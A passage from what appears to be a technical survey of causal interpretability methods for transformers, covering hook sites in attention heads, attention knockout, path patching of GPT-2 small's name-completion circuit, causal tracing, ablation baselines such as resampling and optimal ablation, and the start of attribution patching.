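| Neuron activations | Head outputs and feed-forward outputs |

Each coordinate of a logit vector corresponds to a vocabulary item, and each entry of an attention pattern corresponds to a pair of positions. By contrast, we can rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing the predictions, except for a slight effect from LayerNorm, which depends on the coordinates. Replacing a whole residual vector is therefore the same experiment in any coordinates, but zeroing its 17th entry is a different experiment after each rotation. The "neurons" that Vig and colleagues edited in GPT-2 were individual coordinates of the residual stream.

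Trained models are less symmetrical than their architecture. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the model's directions were random. The outliers remained when they removed the coordinate dependence from normalisation, and rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which ruled out rounding error in the forward pass. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales each parameter's update separately.

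In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for normally distributed coordinates and large when a few coordinates dominate. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

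Adam's dependence on coordinates also affects the maps inside a head. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started two transformers with identical QK maps but rotated query and key coordinates. They remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their QK maps differed by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. A coordinate that stands out in a trained residual stream may therefore result from the training algorithm, and only an intervention can show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

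## Where to intervene in a head, and along which path, 2022 to 2023

An attention head computes its output in several steps, and a researcher can overwrite the value at any of them. Each choice changes only some of the head's variables, so "intervening on head 9.9" can mean at least seven different experiments. The change can then reach the logits by many routes through later layers. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 made such experiments more specific. Attention knockout cuts the link between two token positions, and path patching changes what one component passes to another while holding its other effects fixed.

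### Seven sites in one head

The table follows the order of computation, with $i$ as the query position and $j$ as the key position. The last two columns cover only the head itself, since later layers may respond to any of these edits.

| Site | Name in software | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query $q_i$ | `hook_q` | Row $i$ of the scores and the pattern | Other rows, all keys and values |
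| Key $k_j$ | `hook_k` | Column $j$ of the scores, and pattern rows from $j$ onward | Earlier rows, all queries and values |
| Value $v_j$ | `hook_v` | Results at $j$ and later positions | The whole pattern |
| Score $s_{ij}$ | `hook_attn_scores` | Every weight in row $i$ | Other scores, other rows, all values |
| Weight $A_{ij}$ | `hook_pattern` | One term of the result at $i$ | All other weights, all values |
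| Result vector $r_i$ | `hook_z` | The head output at $i$ | The pattern, the values, other results |
| Head output $W_Or_i$ | `hook_result` | What the head adds at $i$ | Everything earlier in the head |

Editing the residual vector that enters the layer is a broader intervention because it changes the query, key and value at that position in every head of the layer.

The names come from TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for these experiments. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a named step that normally passes its input on unchanged. A researcher can attach a function to it that records, modifies or replaces the value. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.attention*, the scores are the query–key products just before the softmax, and each query has its own row in the pattern.

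Some hook names have more than one meaning, so they need checking before use. In the library's original interface, `hook_result` holds a separate vector for every head. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a page for the newer TransformerLens, lists it as an old alias for a variable with no head index. The same page lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention layer's own output. The first is the second plus the residual vector that entered the layer.

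The last two sites are interchangeable when a researcher copies the whole vector, but only head outputs can be added across heads, because different heads' result vectors have no common coordinates until the output matrices map them into the residual stream. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, added head outputs in Gemma 2 2B, whose result vectors have 256 entries and whose residual stream has 2,304. Wessel averaged each head's output over many prompts, each containing ten examples of a rule such as "the third token repeats the first", and summed the averages of 29 heads. Adding 25 times this sum to the residual stream at layer 12 raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%.

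### Removing one position from the toy head

At position 3, the toy head has weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), values 4, 0 and 2, and a result of 2.5. The measured effect of position 1 on this result depends on the site of the intervention.

| Intervention | Weights at position 3 | Values | Result at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 4, 0, 2 | 2.5 |
| Set the key at position 1 to 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4, 0, 2 | 2.0 |
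| Set the score $s_{31}$ to $-\infty$ | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0, 2 | 1.0 |
| Set the weight $A_{31}$ to 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 4, 0, 2 | 0.5 |
| Set the value at position 1 to 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5 |
| Set the result or head output to 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 4, 0, 2 | 0 |

Zeroing the key at position 1 gives that position a score of 0, the same as the other two, so the head still attends to it.

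Blocking position 1 before the softmax gives 1.0, because the softmax redistributes the lost weight and position 3's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Zeroing position 1's weight after the softmax gives 0.5, because the remaining weights are not rescaled and the row sums to only 0.5. The fall of 1.5 under blocking therefore combines a loss of 2 from position 1 with a gain of 0.5 from position 3.

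Zeroing the weight also leaves some influence from position 1 in place. The result is then

$$r_3=\frac{2}{e^{s_{31}}+2}$$

which still contains position 1's score, because the softmax computed the remaining weights while position 1 was competing for attention. If $s_{31}$ were 0 instead of $\ln 2$, the result would be 0.67 instead of 0.5. The same formula applies when the value is zero. Only blocking before the softmax makes the result at position 3 independent of both the key and the value at position 1.

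Zeroing the weight $A_{31}$ and zeroing the value give the same result at position 3. Zeroing the weight changes only that result, while zeroing the value also changes the result at position 1 from 4 to 0 and at position 2 from 2 to 0. Later layers could carry those changes to position 3.

### Copying the pattern, the values or both

A researcher can also replace a quantity with a copy from a source run instead of removing it. Suppose the source text has the vector $(-1,0,2)^\top$ at positions 1 and 2, and $e_3$ at position 3 as before. The head's pattern at position 3 is then (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), its values are 0, 0 and 2, and its result is 1.

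| Copied into the base run | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | |
| Pattern only | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Values only | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Pattern and values | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The separate changes sum to −2.5, but copying both changes the result by only −1.5. Writing $\Delta A_j$ and $\Delta v_j$ for the differences between source and base gives the reason:

$$\sum_j (A_j+\Delta A_j)(v_j+\Delta v_j)-\sum_j A_jv_j=\sum_j\Delta A_j\,v_j+\sum_jA_j\,\Delta v_j+\sum_j\Delta A_j\,\Delta v_j$$

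The first two sums on the right are the changes produced by the separate experiments. The last sum is an interaction, like the one between direct and indirect effects. Here it equals $(-0.25)(-4)=1$ and comes from position 1. In the base run, the head attends strongly to position 1, and the value there is large. Either change alone reduces that position's contribution, but once the value is zero, attending less to it has no further effect. We therefore can't say that the pattern accounts for one third of the change, or that the values account for more than all of it.

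Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, applied such swaps to two versions of the same model to study why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a final stage of reinforcement learning had increased the effect of these hints. Giving the version from before that stage the later version's attention patterns in six middle layers, or the reverse, moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

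Swapping only the queries moved it 54% to 57% of the way in OLMo. In Tulu, swapping only the queries, only the keys or only the values moved it 33% to 50% of the way. As in the toy head, each swap is a separate experiment, so the percentages need not add up to 100%.

The controls partly support a special role for the six layers. New controls swapped 20 random sets of layers per model, excluding layers already linked to the hints, and every swap moved the effect by less than 30%. Earlier controls had failed in Tulu, where random sets that happened to include layer 17 moved the effect by 63% to 74%. That layer contains a head that strongly affects the answer, so the difference between the two versions can also act through it.

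### Attention knockout

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention links before the softmax to find out when a model combines the parts of a factual prompt. To predict "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, "is owned by". Some attention link has to carry this information to the last position.

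To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$ in layer $l$, they set

$$s_{ij}^{l,h}=-\infty\quad\text{for every head }h\text{ in the layer}$$

This applies the causal mask's rule to an earlier position. Blocking one layer may have little effect, because the information could have moved in the layer before. They therefore blocked a window of consecutive layers, 9 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They slid the window through the network and measured the relative change in the probability of the predicted token. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

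Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other earlier words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later. The order was the same when the prompt named the subject after the relation.

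To test what information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues also multiplied each attention layer's output there by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it to 31.5%. When the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's final token, the figure was 44.4%. These two positions therefore supply much, but not all, of the information the attention layers use.

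Even with a window, the method can miss information about the subject that reaches another word before the window begins and travels to the last position from there. Blocking also increases the weights on the remaining words, as in the toy head, so the measured drop doesn't isolate the blocked words' contribution. Because the rule applies to every head in a layer, it can't show which head carried the information.

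Geva and colleagues say that zeroing value vectors, a method from other 2023 work, has the same blocking effect. Both methods stop the head from copying anything from the blocked position, but they gave different results in the toy head (0.5 and 1.0), so their effect sizes are not interchangeable.

### Turning attention up or down

Knockout is one end of a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues added $\log\lambda$ to the scores of chosen key positions. After the softmax, the weights are

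$$A'_{ij}=\frac{\lambda_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m\lambda_m\,e^{s_{im}}}$$

with $\lambda_j=\lambda$ for the chosen positions and 1 for all others. A $\lambda$ of 1 changes nothing, and a $\lambda$ of 0 adds minus infinity, which is attention knockout. Applied to position 1 of the toy head, the formula gives a result of $(4\lambda+1)/(\lambda+1)$.

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
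| Weight on position 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Close to 1 |
| Result | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Close to 4 |

In Gemma 2 2B, turning down attention by setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the words of the hint, in every layer, removed 75% of the wrong answers that the hint had caused. When the hint named the right option, the same setting removed 76% of the accuracy that the hint had added.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, scaled the head's output instead of its scores. They first ran the head with the chosen links blocked, then added back a multiple $\alpha$ of what the links had contributed:

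$$o_{\text{scaled}}=o_{\text{blocked}}+\alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}}-o_{\text{blocked}})$$

The two methods agree at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ but differ between and above those values. For the toy head, $\alpha=0.5$ gives 1.75 instead of 2.0, and $\alpha=3$ gives 5.5. No attention pattern can produce 5.5, because a weighted average of 4, 0 and 2 is at most 4.

Floro and Benedetto studied how models link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to a related group. They asked models to choose between two people or treat them equally, and measured how much including a person from the related group shifted the model away from equal treatment. Unlike Geva and colleagues, they blocked links only in two or three chosen heads. Cutting the links from the related group to the item reduced the shift by 9% to 23% across eight models, and none of 400 random sets of heads from the same layers had as large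 an effect in the four models they checked. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 usually strengthened the shift, but in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B the effect fell sharply at $\alpha=3$, possibly because head outputs were outside the normal range.

### Path patching

All these interventions act inside one head. A change to the head's output then affects the logits directly and also through every later component that depends on it. Ordinary activation patching measures all these effects together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate them. The method needs a sender, which is one head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual vector from which the model computes its logits. It takes four runs:

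1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the base prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the base prompt again, with the sender set to its source value and all other heads frozen at the values from step 2. Recompute the feed-forward layers and normalisation steps. Record the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run it on the base prompt once more, with nothing frozen. Set only the receivers to their recorded values, let the model recompute everything after them, and measure the logit difference.

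Freezing the heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another head. It doesn't block routes that pass only through feed-forward layers, so a "direct" path in this method can include those layers. Freezing them too would define a narrower path and could change the measured effect.

The two-layer toy model from the previous section shows the difference. Its logit difference at position 3 is 17.5. Each head contributes 2.5 on its own, and the first head's effect on the second head's values contributes the other 12.5. Suppose the source text has $(-1,0,2)^\top$ at all three positions, so that the first head's values and outputs are zero.

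| Experiment on the first head | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | |
| Path patching to the logits | 15.0 | −2.5 |
| Path patching to the second head's values | 5.0 | −12.5 |
| Activation patching | 2.5 | −15.0 |

The two path effects add up exactly only because the second head's attention pattern does not depend on the first head.

Descriptions of activation patching sometimes blur this distinction. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changing one head while all other components keep their original values, and calls the measured quantity a direct effect. In the toy model, the experiment as described gives −2.5, while ordinary activation patching, which recomputes the later components, gives −15.

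### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier example, "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John", which appears twice. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The source prompts had the same wording but three different names, so they contained no information about which of the two original names was the answer.

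They worked backwards from the logits. Path patching from each head to the logits showed that only a few heads had a large direct effect. They then made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that affected their queries, and continued this way towards the input. The resulting circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for a behaviour, had 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Receiver that revealed them | Reported role |
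|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of the name movers | Turn the name movers away from the subject |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Signal that a name has occurred before |
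| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | Give the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of the induction heads | Copy the subject's name to the next position |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, after removal of the name movers | Mostly take over from the name movers |

The circuit contains all three kinds of composition from the 2021 framework. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, the duplicate-token heads act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads act on the induction heads' keys. Each link had to be tested with its own receiver, which ordinary activation patching cannot specify.

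Wang and colleagues checked the roles with other tests, including one of whether the name movers copy names in general. They applied each head's OV map to the residual vector of a name and converted the output to logits. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They tested two possible signals from the S-inhibition heads, the identity of the repeated name and its position. They copied these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. Reversing the position signal alone changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on average. Reversing the identity signal alone lowered the difference only to 1.77. The heads therefore mostly signal the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, its identity.

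Surprisingly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the right name. A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had caused this redundancy, but they did not test this.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name prompts. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the original performance. They used the term "faithfulness" for how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance.

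A circuit can pass this test and still omit components that the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one, either mechanism alone looks faithful. Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that made the results differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test. They also left all the feed-forward layers intact in the circuit, although removing every one after the first makes the model fail at the task.

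The account did predict a new kind of mistake. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

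### Later tests of the circuit

Later studies found that the main heads on Wang and colleagues' list matter, but did not support the idea that the circuit explains the model's behaviour on every prompt. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched each head's result vector at the last position between prompts that differed only in their names. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 again had the largest positive effects, and 10.7 had a strong negative one. Patching head 9.9 alone restored 102% of the logit difference between the two prompts, and 96% with different wording. These percentages are not the head's share of the behaviour, because other heads add to the effect or counteract it.

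*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the rare prompts on which GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. The circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness when average activations replaced the omitted heads, and 0.644 when the replacements came from individual three-name prompts. The 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the original 87%, because the paper rescaled the score so that a model with every head replaced gets 0. With average activations, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model got wrong. On the rest of the prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit chose the right name.

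Errors tend to occur when the two names have similar logits, so a small disturbance could change which name ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, and the circuit still reproduced the errors less often. They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one example, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara". So the original circuit is missing specific influences on the answer, which averaging over mostly correct prompts had hidden.

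Even for correct answers, no single circuit describes how GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, another small model, performs the task, because the mechanism varies with the prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the subject in the first clause. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more clusters, which followed the wording of the template.

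The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many heads, including name mover 9.9, but that head receives different signals at the last position in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that marks the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to it. When the indirect object comes first, this signal is unavailable, and the head depends on more general signals about parallel structure. Patching head 9.9 can therefore show that it matters for both word orders without showing that it uses different signals in each. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions, because they come from comparing which components and directions each circuit uses.

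## What to put in place of an activation, 2022 to 2026

Once researchers have chosen a site and a path, they still have to choose the value to put there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal interpretability, make this value an explicit part of the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}=m(x\mid z=z_1)-m(x\mid \mathrm{do}(z=z_2))$$

Here $m$ is the output measure, $z_1$ is the value that site $z$ takes on prompt $x$, and $z_2$ is its replacement. The formula subtracts the value of $m$ in the changed run from its value in the unchanged run, so its sign is the opposite of Pearl's. Two researchers using the same measure, prompt and site can still report different effects if they choose different values of $z_2$.

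### Six replacements

In the table, $a(x)$ is the site's value on prompt $x$, $M$ is the model, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that compares the changed model's output with the original's.

| Method | Value at the site | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb E_{X}[a(X)]$ | What happens if it contributes its average on every prompt? |
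| Causal tracing | $a(x)$, in a run with noise added to the input embeddings | Can this site restore an answer that the noise destroyed? |
| Patching from a chosen prompt | $a(x')$ | Does the difference between $x$ and $x'$ act through this site? |
| Resample ablation | $a(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random | Does it matter which prompt the value came from? |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_c\,\mathbb E_X\,\mathcal L\big(M(X\mid \mathrm{do}(a=c)),M(X)\big)$ | How well can the rest of the model do without information from this site? |

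To see how far the answers can differ, suppose a site has the value 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half. Later layers square this value, so the output is 0 or 4. The loss is the squared distance from the original output.

| Replacement | New output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8 |
| Mean, which is 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 or 4 | 8 |
| Value from a prompt of the other kind | 4 instead of 0, or 0 instead of 4 | 16 |
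| Optimal constant, about 1.41 | 2 | 4 |

If the site had the value 2 on every prompt, it would carry no information about the prompt. Zeroing it would still increase the loss by 16, while replacing it with the mean, a random resample or the optimal constant would not increase the loss.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

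1. In the clean run, they saved all activations and the probability $P(o)$ of the correct answer $o$, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The probability of the answer fell to $P_*(o)$.
3. In the restored run, they used the same noisy embeddings but reset one activation $h$ to its clean value, which gave the probability $P_{*,h}(o)$.

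The total effect is $P(o)-P_*(o)$, and the indirect effect of $h$ is $P_{*,h}(o)-P_*(o)$. Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored the residual vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, but it still had an effect when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts while processing the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the facts to the end of the prompt.

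*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the method, with the same noise level, on four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the feed-forward layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention.

### Noise compared with another prompt

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the noise affects such results. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in feed-forward effects around layer 16. The peak was hard to see with swapped subjects, and peak values were two to five times as high with noise.

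A possible reason is that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as hiding the name, as it seems to do in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. On ordinary prompts, the name-mover heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping one name for the other reverses the names' roles but leaves this mechanism working. With noise, the name movers gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered only 49% of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after a name swap. Noise also made duplicate-token head 0.10 look harmful, although that head normally helps.

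Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and adding noise only when a prompt has no suitable substitute. They don't dismiss all results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the amount of noise also matters, since a model can still give the correct answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

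The choice of token to replace also changes the result. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the subject, most of their tests missed at least two of the three name movers, but when they changed the first mention of both names, almost every method found all three.

Restoring several layers at once can also exaggerate a peak. Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs in windows of adjacent layers because single layers had small effects. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a peak is an effect of the whole window and can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

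### The direction of patching

A researcher can run a model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then copy activation values from one run into the other. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run to test whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the site is necessary to maintain it.

Suppose heads A and B output $a=b=1$ in the clean run and $a=b=0$ in the corrupted run. A later feed-forward layer computes either AND, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both heads output 1, or OR, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, which is 1 if at least one does.

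| Run | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A's clean value | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A's corrupted value | 0 | 1 |

Both patched runs contain one clean head and one corrupted head, so they give the same output, but the measured effects differ because the runs start from different baselines. In the AND circuit, denoising head A changes nothing, but noising it removes the behaviour. In the OR circuit, denoising head A fully restores the behaviour, but noising it changes nothing. Testing single heads in only one direction will therefore miss both heads in one of the two circuits.

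Denoising can also hide earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean value recovers the answer, because that value already includes the information the head copied. The head still matters, since noising it would break the behaviour.

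Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, scored sets of heads on removal and recovery. They gave Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, long strings of the symbols B and C, and measured how the logit difference between two arbitrary answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They tested removal by zeroing the heads. They tested recovery by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from strings with the other number of Bs, then checking how closely this reproduced the change.

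When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the change, and patching that head alone came within 3% of the full change on average. When the Cs came first, zeroing 12 heads removed 66% of the change, and patching them missed the full change by 24%. Zeroing could have removed the change by damaging the model generally, but patching can recover it only by producing a shift of the right size in the right direction.

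### Self-repair

Real models contain structures like the OR circuit. When a researcher removes one component, later ones may compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite 2023 work on the "Hydra effect" in which later components made up for about 70% of what the removed component contributed.

At that rate, removing a head that adds 3 to the logit difference lowers the difference by only 0.9. A head that adds 1 and has no backup would look more important than the first. Path patching from the first head to the logits would still show the full 3, because it keeps later heads from responding.

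The 70% is a share of the removed component's own contribution, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% drop after removing GPT-2 small's three name movers, which is a share of the model's whole logit difference.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for replacing an activation with its value on a random prompt. Researchers who call a component unimportant for a task usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, and rarely that later layers ignore the output entirely. Random resampling tests this claim because it keeps the component's usual range of values but breaks their link to the current prompt. Replacing the output with zero or its mean also removes the variation, and may use a value the component never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced an automatic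 circuit search called ACDC, repeats this objection.

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from one component to a whole explanation. Suppose the explanation is that site A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Replacing A's value with its value from another input should then make no difference, as long as the first number in that input gives the same result on the check. Taking everything else that feeds into A from unrelated inputs should make no difference either. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making every swap the explanation permits. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

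Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%. A more detailed explanation that combined their claims scored 72%.

In the simple account of induction heads, the keys come from a previous-token head, and the queries and values come straight from the token embeddings. This account recovered 35% of performance in a two-layer attention-only model. An expanded account, in which the heads could also match three consecutive tokens and use more information from the first layer, recovered 86%. The simple account is therefore correct about the main connection but leaves out much of what these heads use.

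An incorrect or incomplete explanation can still score highly. If two features always occur together in the data, the swaps cannot distinguish them. An explanation that omits harmful components, such as the negative name movers, can score too high because the swaps disable those components. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that the method mainly contributed negative results about existing explanations, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

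### Optimal ablation

Resampling also has a disadvantage, because the inserted value carries information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two harmful effects of a replacement, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current prompt, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflict with information from other components.

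Li and Janson therefore replace the activation with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of the constants it might take, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the squaring example, the optimal constant gives a loss of 4 and a random resample gives an expected loss of 8, so half of the resample's loss comes from spoofing. For real models there is no formula for the constant, so they search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

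The comparison covered every attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. The chosen prompts had the same wording but different names.

| Method | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median) | Rank correlation with patching from a chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
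| Chosen prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

About nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from inserting the zero rather than from removing the component's information. Optimal ablation agreed best with patching from a chosen prompt, but it doesn't require designing a matching prompt.

Replacement values also affect how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections and replaced everything outside them. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with values from chosen prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Part of this advantage may arise because the search fits the constants to the task. A constant can carry information that all the prompts share, such as that the answer is a name, though not information about one prompt.

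Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings. The probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so the constant gave a sharper contrast between layers. Three single attention layers each recovered more than 8% with the constant.

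### Estimating every patch at once

Testing each site separately takes one forward pass per site. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let $\mathcal L(n)$ be the output measure as a function of the value at one site, with $n(x)$ its value in the base run and $n(x')$ its value in the source run. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

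$$\mathcal L(n(x'))-\mathcal L(n(x))\approx\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}\right|_{n=n(x)}$$

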